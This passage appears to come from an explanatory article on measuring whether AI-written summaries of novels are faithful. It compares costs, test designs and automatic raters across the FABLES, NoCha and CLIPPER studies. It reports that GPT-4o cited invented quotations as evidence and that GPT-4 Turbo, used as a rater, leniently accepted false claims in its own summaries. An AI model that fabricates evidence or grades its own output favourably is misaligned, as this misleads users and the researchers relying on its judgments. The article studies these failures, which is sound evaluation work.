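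The published labels could supply the claims but not the correct answers. Treating the original reader's label as correct would give readers an unfair advantage, because non-readers would be wrong whenever they disagreed with that label. Someone outside all four groups would have to read each book and settle every disputed claim, including those that both groups accepted but a later check found false.

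The number of false claims matters most for the size of the test. Suppose that readers catch 80% of them and non-readers with the text catch 60%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of false claims that each group judges, p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 0.8 and 0.6, n is about 78. Claims about the same book are not independent, so a realistic number might be twice that. Only about 8% of the claims in the original collection were labelled unfaithful, so a random sample containing 156 false claims would need almost 2,000 claims. It would be more practical to include most of the known errors and mix them with true claims, although people may become more suspicious when they see so many errors.

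Researchers should report the results separately for each type of error, along with how often readers and non-readers rejected true claims. Non-readers would probably do about as well as readers at catching wrong names, places and dates, but worse at catching wrong motives and invented scenes. If so, a study could have anyone with a searchable copy check the names, places and dates, so that readers could spend their time on the remaining claims and on comments about the whole summary.

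## What the work costs

Payments to readers make up nearly all of the direct cost of *FABLES*. Kim and colleagues paid $200 per book, and for that a reader labelled the claims from all five summaries. With 26 books, this comes to $5,200. Readers took about 11 hours per book on average, or about 286 hours in all. The unit costs follow by division:

- $5,200 ÷ 130 summaries = $40 per summary
- $5,200 ÷ 3,158 claims = $1.65 per claim
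- $200 ÷ 11 hours = about $18 per hour
- 11 hours ÷ 121 claims per book = about five and a half minutes per claim

That time also covers finding quotations, writing reasons and commenting on each summary.

The time readers needed varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.3 hours. With a flat fee, a reader who needed one standard deviation less than the average, about 4.7 hours, earned about $43 an hour. One who needed 17.3 hours earned less than $12 an hour. The slowest readers may also have been the most careful, so a flat fee can pay the lowest hourly rate for the best work. Hourly pay would avoid this, but the researchers would not know the total cost until the readers had finished.

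Readers' fees were $5,200, about 95% of the $5,496 total. Generating the 130 summaries cost about $288, of which GPT-4 accounted for $169 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $3, although both worked with the same small chunks. Extracting the claims cost about $8. The second readers for two of the books cost $200 to $250 each. Their fees are apparently not in the total, because 26 fees of $200 already account for the whole $5,200.

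Most of the money went on checking claims that turned out to be faithful. Dividing $5,200 by the 247 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed gives about $21 per error. Mixtral's 26 summaries cost $1,040 to judge and contained about 82 unfaithful claims, or $13 per error. The 24 usable summaries by Claude 3 Opus cost $960 and contained 12, or $80 per error. Each error therefore costs more to find in a better model's summaries, even if the price per claim stays the same.

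### What hiring existing readers saves

Karpinska and colleagues allow eight to ten hours for reading an average book. At $18 an hour, paying for that time would add about $145 to $180 to the $200 that each book already costs, raising the total for the 26 books from $5,200 to between about $9,000 and $9,900. Hiring people who have already read the book thus cuts the cost by 42% to 48%, but $200 per book is still a lot for five pages of summary.

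The saving from hiring someone who has already read the book depends on how many summaries they judge, because a person has to read the book only once. With one summary per book, judging costs $40 and reading would add $145 to $180, so the saving is about 80%. With 20 summaries per book, it is less than 20%. The saving also depends on the book's length. By the same estimate, a Tessa Bailey romance of about 50,000 tokens takes three to four hours to read, and *Fourth Wing*, at 244,000 tokens, takes 15 to 19.

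This calculation leaves out several things. Someone who finished the book yesterday would probably need fewer searches than someone who read it a year ago, so faster labelling would offset part of the reading time, and the labels might be better. Researchers who pay for reading can choose the books, while those who rely on people who have already read a book have to spend time finding them. Paid readers might accept a lower rate for reading a novel than for checking claims, or might skim it. The eight to ten hours are a rough minimum, and nobody timed the *FABLES* readers when they first read the books.

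### Two other kinds of work

Chang and colleagues paid proofreaders $15 per summary to mark confusing passages without seeing the book. Each summary took about half an hour, so the 200 summaries, two for each of 100 books, cost $3,000 and took 100 hours. Judging a summary against the book, as in *FABLES*, cost 2.7 times as much and took more than four times as long.

NoCha paid readers $3 to $5 for each pair of claims they wrote. The consent form listed payments of $45 for 15 pairs or $100 for 30. Readers wrote about six to ten pairs an hour.

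| | Chang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Karpinska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mark confusing passages, without the book | Label claims, with reasons and quotations | Write pairs of true and false claims |
| Price | $15 per summary | $40 per summary | $3 to $5 per pair |
| Time | 30 minutes per summary | 2.2 hours per summary | 6 to 10 minutes per pair |
| Hourly rate | $30 | $18 | $18 to $30 |
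| Total for this work | $3,000 | $5,200 | $2,800 |
| Total hours | 100 | 286 | 100 to 167 |

The totals in the table cover only the main task of each study. Chang and colleagues spent another $419 on having the proofreaders review 1,659 marks, some made by people and some by GPT-4. Each mark cost about 25 cents to review, because judging whether someone else's question is reasonable takes much less time than finding the problem. Having people compare pairs of summaries for preference cost another $1,500. This brought the total for human work to about $4,900, close to the readers' fees in *FABLES*, though the study by Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

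They also calculate that their automatic score saved $15,000 and 500 hours of human work. At $15 and half an hour per summary, that is 1,000 summaries. The saving does not subtract the $10,000 they spent on model calls, although that sum paid for writing the summaries as well as scoring them.

Writing the NoCha claims cost $2,800. That is less than $3 per pair, probably because volunteers wrote some of them. Karpinska and colleagues paid another $285 to have new readers check a sample, at $1.66 to $2.77 per claim. They also paid $242, or $2 per pair, to have people judge how much of the book each claim depended on. The total was about $3,330, or $3.33 per pair.

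### The researchers' own hours

The $3,330 does not include the researchers' time. Karpinska and colleagues report that the two of them who worked with the readers each spent about 160 hours collecting the pairs. Together, they spent about 19 minutes on each pair, while writing one took six to ten minutes.

At the writers' rate of $18 to $30 an hour, these hours would cost $5,760 to $9,600. The full cost of the collection would then be about $9,100 to $12,900, or $9 to $13 per pair instead of $3.33. These estimates may be low, since the researchers' time is arguably worth more than the freelancers' rate. Their work is also the hardest part to hand over, because the 97% agreement between readers depends on someone first removing the unclear claims.

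The $5,200 for *FABLES* likewise covers only the readers' pay. Kim and colleagues also had to recruit readers, buy and convert the books, build the annotation page, trace a sample of claims back to the summaries, and sort the reasons for 247 rejections. The sorting alone would take about 41 hours at ten minutes per rejection. A similar study would need to budget for a researcher's salary as well as the readers' pay.

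### The price of a model's label

An automatic rater, a language model that labels claims in place of a reader, was not much cheaper than a reader in 2024 if it received the whole book. Kim and colleagues tested 723 claims about seven novels, giving Claude 3 Opus one claim and the full novel each time. This cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim, which was 17 cents less than a reader. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $720, or $1.00 per claim. The readers also supplied quotations and comments, and even the better of the two models missed too many errors to replace them.

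The labels were expensive because the model had to process the entire novel again for each claim. The seven books average about 98,000 tokens. If the claims were spread evenly over the books, the model processed 723 × 98,000, or about 70.9 million tokens. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude 3 Opus, which gives $1,064 for the input. This is almost exactly the reported bill, so the answers added almost nothing to the cost.

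The NoCha experiments show the same pattern on a larger scale. Testing Claude 3 Opus on 937 claim pairs cost an estimated $3,350, or $1.79 per claim, which is within the range paid to human checkers. Karpinska and colleagues spent about $8,000 running the commercial models, more than twice what they paid people, and apparently another $3,000 choosing a prompt. Searching the book first and giving GPT-4o only the best excerpts cost far less, at $330 to test all the claims with three different numbers of excerpts.

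Since then, the price per token has fallen, and providers have started to offer *prompt caching*. The provider keeps a processed copy of the beginning of a prompt, so later prompts that start with the same text cost less. To use caching, a researcher puts the novel first and the claim after it. The first claim about a book then costs slightly more than usual, and the rest cost much less.

Suppose a researcher uses Claude Opus 5 to check 100 claims about *Yellowface*, which is 114,346 tokens long. According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, a million tokens costs $5 as ordinary input, $6.25 as input stored for five minutes, $0.50 as stored input that a later prompt reuses, and $25 as output.

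1. The first prompt stores the book: 114,346 tokens at $6.25 per million is $0.71.
2. The other 99 prompts reuse it: 99 × 114,346 tokens at $0.50 per million is $5.66.
3. The model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per claim: 100,000 tokens at $25 per million is $2.50.

The total cost is $8.87, or about nine cents per claim. Without caching, the input alone would cost $57. Labels from a reader would cost $1.65 each, or $165 in total.

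The figures below repeat the calculation for all 723 claims, again with 1,000-token answers. They leave out the claim and the instructions, which are too short to affect the total much.

| Model | Input without caching | Input with caching | Answers | Per claim, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $355 | $39 | $18 | $0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $284 | $17 | $14 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $709 | $79 | $36 | $0.16 |

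Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reusing stored text with Claude Opus 5.5. This is 5% of the ordinary input price, which is therefore $4. The table assumes that output costs five times as much as input, as it does for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, costs $10 per million tokens for input, $12.50 for storing text, $1 for reusing it and $50 for output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

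At these prices, a reader's label costs 10 to 37 times as much as a model's. Most of the difference comes from caching. Without it, GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.03 per claim, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. Cheaper models narrow the gap between the two ways of working. OpenAI charges some business customers only $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so the 70.9 million tokens would cost $142 even without caching.

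Several things could raise these estimates. A model that reasons at length may write far more than 1,000 tokens per claim. At 5,000, the answers from Claude Opus 5 would cost $90, more than twice the cost of the cached input. Anthropic also introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, so the same novels may now contain more tokens than in 2024, which would raise the input cost in proportion. OpenAI doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a single claim about Sarah J. Maas's *House of Flame and Shadow*, one of the longest novels in NoCha, would cost $6.69 without caching. With caching it would cost about 67 cents plus the answer.

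Both companies also charge half price for requests that can wait. Anthropic lets customers combine this discount with caching, which could cut the cost of the 723 claims to about $29 with Claude Opus 5. The saving may be smaller, because the cached copy expires after a few minutes and the researcher does not control when each request runs.

### How the bill grows

Reader fees grow in proportion to the number of books, the number of models and the number of readers per book:

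reader fees = $40 × books × models × readers per book

Each summary also takes about 2.2 hours. The last column below shows the estimated cost of labeling the same claims with Claude Opus 5, using caching and 1,000-token answers, for books and claim lists like those in *FABLES*.

| Books | Models | Readers per book | Reader fees | Reader hours | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5 | 1 | $5,200 | 286 | $290 |
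| 26 | 5 | 2 | $10,400 | 572 | $290 |
| 26 | 10 | 1 | $10,400 | 572 | $560 |
| 52 | 5 | 1 | $10,400 | 572 | $580 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | $20,000 | 1,100 | $1,110 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | $80,000 | 4,400 | $2,150 |

The $5,200 in the second row is probably too low. Twenty-four of the *FABLES* books never had a second reader, so a researcher might have to pay someone to read each novel before labelling, at $345 to $380 per book for both. A second reader for all 26 books would then cost about $9,000 to $10,000.

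The three ways of spending $10,400 also have different benefits. A second reader shows how far the labels can be trusted, five more models allow more comparisons, and doubling the number of books improves the accuracy of the overall percentages the most. If claims about the same book are weakly correlated (ρ = 0.05), doubling the books reduces the margin of error on the share of faithful claims from about 4 points to less than 3.

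Adding a model later can cost more than the formula suggests. Judging its summaries of the 26 books would cost $1,040 if the original readers are still available and still remember the books. Otherwise, new readers are needed, who may be stricter or more lenient than the original ones, so the new model's score will not be comparable with the others. One remedy is to have each new reader also judge an old summary of the same book, which doubles the price to $2,080 per model. The new readers must have read the same novels, which by then may be two or three years old.

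## Having readers write test claims instead of judging summaries

A reader's verdict on a summary applies only to that summary, so someone who knows the novel has to judge again when a new model comes out. Karpinska and colleagues avoided this in NoCha by having readers write claims about the books instead. The researchers can test any later model on the same claims, as long as it can take in a whole novel.

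### A true claim and its false twin

For each pair, the reader writes a true statement about an event or character, then a false version that differs only in the false detail, and explains the error. Karpinska and colleagues told writers not to simply swap in a random name. They wanted false claims that are partly true, because they had noticed that models struggle most with those. In their example, the false claim is that Martha marries the art broker Jonathan Strong despite her romantic ties with Patrick. She does marry Strong, but her romance with Patrick begins later. A model that found the wedding and the romance but missed their order would accept the claim.

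The 1,001 pairs cover 67 books, with 4 to 46 pairs per book. Karpinska and colleagues found that good pairs became much harder to write after the first 10 or 15 for each book, so the collection can grow only by adding books.

In about 30% of the pairs, a model wrote one of the two claims and the reader wrote the other. Some of the model-written claims come from *FABLES*, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo produced others. The errors in these roughly 300 pairs are probably closer to those in real summaries than the errors in the other pairs. But Karpinska and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and a model may be unusually likely to accept false claims it wrote itself.

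### How a model gets half a pair right

The project's website, NoCha, shows one pair in full, about Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a key from Rona's wooden chest opens, despite her skills as an "Apoth." In the false claim, she uses those skills to identify the portal type. The reader explained that the supposed key is the cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify.

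A model receives the whole novel and one claim, and must explain its reasoning in a paragraph before answering true or false. It sees the other claim only in a separate prompt. In one test with this pair, the model rejected the true claim, saying the key had not come from Rona's chest. When it checked the false claim, it did not dispute the detail about the chest and correctly answered false. If the test had contained only the false claim, the model would have received full credit.

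The main measure in NoCha is therefore *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model labels both claims correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. A model that labels every claim true would get half the claims right but none of the pairs.

The published counts of correct labels are enough to work out how the six commercial models failed. The figures below are percentages of the pairs each model answered.

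| Model | Pairs answered | Both right | Called both true | Called both false | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 55.8 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 514 | 48.1 | 11.7 | 35.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 41.0 | 14.3 | 42.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 40.2 | 17.0 | 38.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 515 | 34.2 | 17.5 | 43.9 | 4.5 |

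GPT-4o failed on 273 pairs, and in 258 of them it gave both claims the same label. People make a different kind of mistake. The reader who misremembered the length of an engagement got both claims in that pair wrong because both answers followed from the same false memory. The models seem to have judged the wording of each claim separately, without first working out what happens in the novel.

The table also shows that only GPT-4o was balanced between accepting and rejecting claims. Claude 3 Opus accepted them too often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same company, rejected them too often.

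### Results for the models of 2024

GPT-4o had the highest pair accuracy, both overall and on the pairs that all six commercial models answered, where it scored 58.2%. None of the five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, beat chance. The best of them, Command R, reached 22.5%. Some of the others scored far below chance because they gave nearly every claim the same label. LongLLaMA, a small model, correctly labeled 63.8% of the true claims and 19.7% of the false ones, but got only 4.9% of the pairs right.

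Karpinska and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 55.8% with a human accuracy of about 97%, but GPT-4o's figure is for pairs of claims and the human figure is for single claims. If the readers' mistakes are independent, they should get 0.974 × 0.974, or about 95%, of pairs right, which agrees with the paper's count of 72 correct pairs out of 76. However, the paper also traces all four wrong labels to just two pairs, which would mean 74 correct pairs, or 97%. GPT-4o labelled 76.7% of single claims correctly, so it trailed the readers by about 21 points on claims and, using the 95% figure, 39 on pairs.

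The models did worst when the evidence was scattered through the book. On the 121 pairs for which readers had judged how much text a person would need to check the claims, the six commercial models together had a pair accuracy of 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6% when it took a longer passage, and 41.6% when it took information from across the book. The 59.8% figure is based on only 82 answers.

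Even 59.8% is low compared with scores on "needle in a haystack" tests, where a model has to find a sentence that testers have hidden in a long text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a standard version of that test and 40.2% on NoCha. A planted sentence stands out because it usually has nothing to do with the text around it, while a detail about a character is surrounded by hundreds of other details about the same character.

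All six models did worst on speculative fiction and best on historical fiction. Length doesn't seem to be the main reason. The speculative novels are the longest, averaging 148,000 tokens, but the models did better on the historical novels, which average 133,000, than on the contemporary ones, which average 115,000. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a model can use general knowledge when a novel is set in the real world, but has to get the rules of an invented world from the text. They add that it may be easier to write hard claims about some kinds of books.

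A more direct test of the effect of surrounding text used four collections of short stories, giving the models either the whole collection or only the story that a claim was about. Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse with the whole collection. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did substantially worse, while the two Gemini models were fairly stable. Every model still made mistakes with a single story, so a shorter text would not solve the whole problem.

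### Right answers with wrong explanations

Three of the authors checked 293 explanations that models had given for correct labels, all about novels these authors had read. About a third of the explanations were wrong. The share of wrong explanations was 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o, 28.3% for Gemini Pro 1.5, 45.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.9% for Gemini Flash 1.5.

One false claim about the mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* was that the narrator gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. In fact, he hints at it early, when he mentions that the inspiration for his book came from a drink with the victim, who is later poisoned. GPT-4o correctly rejected the claim, but as evidence it cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon in the prologue, where the narrator is only listing things that mystery novels usually put in a prologue.

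GPT-4o also made up evidence. It correctly rejected a claim about Laura McHugh's thriller *Safe and Sound*, but quoted a sentence in which a man grabs the heroine by the neck. Neither the sentence nor the attack is in the book.

Pair accuracy gives less credit for lucky guesses, but a model can still label both claims correctly for bad reasons. Quotations are not a reliable sign of good reasoning. Claude 3 Opus used quotation marks in about half of its answers, far more often than the other models, and the quotations that Karpinska and colleagues checked were real. But answers with quotations were no more likely to be correct than answers without them.

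### Later scores and the remaining gap

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) gives the top score on NoCha at the time as 67.4%, by o1-preview, an early OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. That score was about 30% of the way from GPT-4o's score to the readers' 95%, although the two models may not have answered the same pairs. For this reason, the project's leaderboard lists the number of pairs attempted next to each score.

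Models in 2026 are several generations newer than o1-preview, so its 67.4% is a poor guide to what they can do. Results on other tests suggest large gains since 2024. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a collection of long-text tasks in English and Chinese, GPT-4o scored 49.4%, GPT-5 72.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.4%, though the two newer models reached only 48% and 51% on the hardest tasks. These scores cannot be converted into pair accuracy, but the best current models would probably score much higher than 67.4% on NoCha. It is harder to guess whether they would match the readers.

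Only Karpinska and colleagues can test a model on the full collection, as Karpinska did for Pham and colleagues. Other papers that report a NoCha score may have used only the 63 public pairs. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), for example, applies the NoCha prompt to passages retrieved from the books. Unless such a paper states that it had access to the full collection, its scores should not be compared with those on the leaderboard.

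Contamination probably explains little of the 2024 results. Without the four classics, GPT-4o's pair accuracy falls only from 55.8% to 55.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rises from 41.0% to 42.0%. Contamination is a bigger concern for later models, especially on the claims taken from *FABLES*, which have been online with their labels since 2024.

The 164 pairs that the team added in November 2024 offer a partial check on whether models remembered the books. According to *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team tested the new pairs on models that had beaten chance on the old ones, usually only the latest from each family. A model that does much better on the old pairs may have remembered those books. But the team had also put more emphasis on long-range reasoning in the new pairs and kept only its best writers, so the new pairs could simply be harder. To separate the two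 explanations, the same writers would have to write pairs about older and newer novels at the same time, and the newer novels would have to be more recent than the model's training data.

### Letting a model write the pairs

Pham and colleagues wanted thousands of claim pairs to train models on, far more than they could afford to buy from readers. They used 479 novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, averaging about 90,000 tokens. Their method, CLIPPER, has a model shorten each book before any claims are written:

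1. GPT-4o summarizes the book in about 600 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outlines each chapter, with a synopsis, five to seven major events and a list of characters. The outlines for a whole book come to about 8,700 tokens.
2. Claude writes pairs of true and false claims from these materials, with an explanation that cites chapters. Half of the claims combine events from at least two chapters, and the other half concern a single chapter.
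3. Claude removes duplicates, which make up 59.4% of the claims. GPT-4o then checks the claims against the outlines and removes another 2.4%.

The result was about 19,000 claims at 5 cents each, or about $950 in total. A claim written by a reader costs about $1.70, so that many written by readers would have cost over $32,000.

To find out whether the outlines helped, the researchers also had Claude write claims directly from the full text of the books. They checked a sample from each method by hand, using the same six novels.

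| Share of claims (%) | From the full text (52 claims) | From outlines and summary (66 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | 26.9 | 83.3 |
| Invalid, such as a "false" claim that is true | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Explanation cites the wrong chapters | 28.9 | 4.6 |
| Claim gives away where to look | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Duplicate | 17.3 | 3.0 |

Most of the improvement is in the explanations, duplicates and giveaways. The outlines made little difference to whether the claims were right, since each sample contained six invalid claims. One reason may be that GPT-4o checked the claims against the outlines and not the novels, so a claim based on an error in an outline would pass. Pham and colleagues did not ask Claude to check its claims against the full text because that is the same task as NoCha, on which Claude's pair accuracy was 40.3%.

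An error rate of 9% matters more for testing than for training. If 9% of the claims in a test have the wrong label, a perfect model would score about 91% on single claims and possibly less on pairs, so the test could not rank models that are nearly perfect. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%, because the estimate comes from only 66 claims, six of them invalid.

The generated claims are also easier than NoCha's. After training on them, the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 27.9% to 76.0% on a test made by the same method, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Part of that difference may come from learning the style of the generated claims, but models that had not trained on them also scored higher on the generated test. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 51.0% on that test and 24.1% on NoCha.

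Pham and colleagues think the reason is that readers write about small details that an outline leaves out. For example, the length of an engagement that a novel mentions only once would probably not be among the five to seven major events of a chapter. Their books also differ from those in NoCha, because they are old and none is longer than 128,000 tokens. They checked whether the models' possible familiarity with these classics affected the results and found no effect, but the models were small, and larger ones might remember more.

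A test written by one model may also favour related models. Karpinska and colleagues note that GPT-4o got one of the highest scores on another set of long-text questions, which GPT-4o had written.

Generated pairs are therefore useful for training and for rough comparisons of weak models. Testing strong models requires pairs written by readers, or at least a reader to check every generated pair. Checking a pair could cost as much as writing one, as it did in NoCha.

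### What the pairs measure

Pair accuracy measures how well a model can check claims about a book, not how often its own summaries are wrong. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% on pair accuracy, but readers in *FABLES* judged 90.9% of the claims in its summaries faithful. A model writing a summary can choose which events to mention, and it will usually mention those the novel makes clearest. In NoCha, the readers choose what the claims are about and try to make them difficult. False claims are also far more common in NoCha than in real summaries.

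The pairs also don't measure the faults that readers noticed in whole summaries, such as a missing plot twist, too much space given to the ending, or vague statements about themes. A model could score 100% on NoCha and still write a summary of *Divine Rivals* that doesn't mention that Carver is Roman.

A model that is better at checking claims might still write more accurate summaries, since both tasks require it to keep track of the plot. Only Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo both took the full NoCha test and wrote summaries for *FABLES*. Claude did better on both, but two models are too few to establish a relationship. Testing for one would require readers to judge summaries by perhaps ten models with known NoCha scores, at $40 per summary.

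## Replacing the reader with a language model

NoCha tests models on claims that people wrote to be difficult. Readers in *FABLES* instead had to find the few false claims among the many true ones in a real summary. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whether an automatic rater could replace those readers.

### The test on seven books

Giving a model a whole novel for every claim was expensive, so Kim and colleagues chose seven books that were shorter than 125,000 tokens and had at least one claim their reader had called unfaithful: *Yellowface*, *Viciously Yours*, *Six Scorched Roses*, *Sorrow and Bliss*, *She Is a Haunting*, Natasha Bishop's *Only for the Week* and Catherine Chidgey's *Pet*. They dropped the 143 claims that readers had found partly supported or impossible to verify, which left 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones, 723 in total.

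The prompt gave the model a context and a statement, told it to use the context, and asked whether the statement was true or false. It included no examples and did not ask for any reasoning. Only the context and the model changed:

- GPT-4 Turbo received the claim with no text from the book.
- GPT-4 Turbo received the passages that the reader had quoted for that claim.
- GPT-4 Turbo received five passages of up to 256 tokens each, which the keyword-search method BM25 had picked using the claim as its query.
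- GPT-4 Turbo received the whole book.
- Claude 3 Opus received the whole book.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are really errors) with recall (the share of errors that the rater flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Given the whole book, Claude 3 Opus flagged 72 claims as false. Readers had rejected 41 of these, so its precision was 41/72, or 0.57. Readers had rejected 69 claims in total, so its recall was 41/69, or 0.59. Its F1 score was 0.58.

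The table adds two imaginary raters for comparison, one that flags every claim and one that accepts every claim. Kim and colleagues published counts only for the two whole-book settings. The counts marked "about" follow from the two F1 scores in the same row.

| Context | Rater | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims | Errors caught, of 69 | True claims rejected, of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
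| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 | about 55 | about 534 |
| Reader's quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 | about 57 | about 315 |
| Search results | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 | about 41 | about 219 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |
| Flags every claim | | 0 | 0.174 | 69 | 654 |
| Accepts every claim | | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

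The high scores on faithful claims mean little because nine in ten of the claims were faithful. A rater that accepted every claim would score 0.950, better than GPT-4 Turbo with the whole book and almost as good as Claude. On unfaithful claims, a rater that flagged everything would score 0.174, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo without any text. GPT-4 Turbo without text rejected about 80% of claims whether they were faithful or not, so its labels didn't help tell the two apart.

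GPT-4 Turbo with search results caught the same number of errors as Claude with the whole book, but it rejected about seven times as many true claims. Someone checking GPT-4 Turbo's flags would have gone through about 260 claims to find 41 errors, compared with 72 claims for Claude.

### What the raters would have done to the ranking

Researchers often want a rater only to compare models, and for that purpose its mistakes could cancel out. In total, Claude's almost did. It missed 28 errors and rejected 31 true claims, so it would have rated 90.0% of claims as faithful, compared with 90.5% for the readers.

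But the mistakes don't cancel out within each model's summaries. The figures below are the shares of claims each rater would have called faithful, calculated from the published counts for the whole-book settings. They differ from the full study's scores because they cover seven books and leave out partial support.

| Summaries written by | Readers | Claude 3 Opus as rater | GPT-4 Turbo as rater |
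|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.3 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 84.0 |
| Mixtral | 88.9 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.3 | 89.5 | 97.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |

Claude would have ranked the best and worst models correctly but dropped GPT-4 from second to fourth. GPT-4 Turbo would have ranked its own summaries first and GPT-4's last. It accepted all 107 true claims from its own summaries and 14 of the 17 false ones.

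One explanation is that a model judges its own writing leniently. The claims may also have been hard to catch, since Claude missed eight of the same 17. *Six Scorched Roses* probably contributed too, because GPT-4 Turbo had invented a plot about influencers for that book from the author's social media accounts, and as a rater it received the same file with the same closing pages. On average, GPT-4 Turbo caught 29% of the false claims about that novel, and Claude caught 67%.

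These figures for GPT-4 Turbo need some caution, because the paper gives its F1 score on errors in its own summaries as 0.109, but the published counts give 0.30. The overall scores do match the counts. There is too little data to test whether Claude also favours its own summaries, since readers found only one error in its summaries of these seven books, and Claude missed it.

### Which errors the raters missed

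Kim and colleagues took the errors that the raters had accepted as true and sorted them by the reasoning needed to reject them. Of the 28 that Claude accepted, 21 (75%) were indirect, meaning that a reader needed more than one step to reject them. Four could be rejected with one fact, two depended on a subjective judgment, and one needed outside information. Of the errors that GPT-4 Turbo accepted, 73% were indirect.

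Of the unfaithful claims about the seven books, 62.8% were indirect. If that share applies to all 69, Claude missed about half of the 43 indirect errors and about a quarter of the other 26. This fits the idea that models struggle when rejecting a claim takes several steps, but with only 28 missed errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two raters mostly missed the same errors. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 24 of the 28 errors that Claude accepted, so using it as a second rater would have caught only four more and added false alarms.

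Of Claude's mistakes, 23.1% involved claims about something other than the narrative, 20.5% involved judgments that rest on common sense, and 12.8% involved confusion between characters.

### Why the readers' quotations helped so little

The readers' quotations should have been the best evidence, since people who knew the book had chosen them for each claim. Even with these quotations, GPT-4 Turbo rejected almost half of the true claims. For *Sorrow and Bliss*, it accepted on average only 34% of the true claims.

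The readers had picked the quotations to support their own labels, with the rest of the novel in mind. The rater had only the passages, so it lacked the same names and context that an outsider checking the labels would lack. The prompt also allowed only two answers, so "false" was a reasonable choice when a quotation neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

The length of the quotations supports the same conclusion. Across all 26 books, the claims that GPT-4 Turbo accepted came with an average of 244 tokens of quotation, and the claims it rejected came with 149. The search results were much longer, at about 1,140 tokens, and led GPT-4 Turbo to reject fewer true claims.

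Longer search results improved the scores further, but never to the level reached with the whole book. Five passages also cannot show that an invented scene, such as Patricia's confrontation with June in *Yellowface*, is missing from the rest of the book.

### How well a second reader would have scored

Kim and colleagues concluded that even Claude was too unreliable to replace a reader. Claude scored 0.582, which is low compared with a perfect 1, but a human reader wouldn't score 1 on this test either.

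A second reader labelled 115 of the claims in *FABLES*. The published agreement is consistent with about 10 claims that both readers rejected and 10 that only one rejected. If the first reader's labels are treated as correct, the second reader's F1 score on errors would be about 0.67. Cohen's kappa was 0.62 between the two readers. Calculated from the counts above, kappa was 0.54 between the readers and Claude and 0.32 between the readers and GPT-4 Turbo.

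Claude was therefore closer to a second reader than its F1 score suggests. But the comparison favours Claude, because only the second reader had to judge partly supported and unverifiable claims, which are the hardest to agree on. The human figures also come from only two books.

### VeriTrail: following a claim back through the summaries

The whole-book raters had to find the evidence for a claim in an entire novel. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the intermediate summaries to narrow the search. In hierarchical merging, each summary comes from a few earlier texts. VeriTrail records these links and follows them backwards.

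1. A claim extractor called Claimify turns the final summary into separate claims.
2. A language model splits each claim into its parts. The parts help it look for evidence but don't get labels of their own.
3. The program takes the texts that the final summary was based on and numbers their sentences. The model returns the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that some part of the claim is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the evidence cannot include an invented quotation.
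4. The model labels the claim "fully supported," "not fully supported" or "inconclusive." It sees a summary of the selected sentences or, if they come from the book itself, the full chunk. If it selected no sentences, the claim is not fully supported.
5. The program moves one level closer to the book. If the claim was supported or inconclusive, it checks only the sources of the texts that provided evidence. If the claim was not supported, it checks the sources of every text from the last round, in case the model overlooked something.
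6. It stops when no unchecked sources are left or when the claim has failed a set number of rounds in a row.

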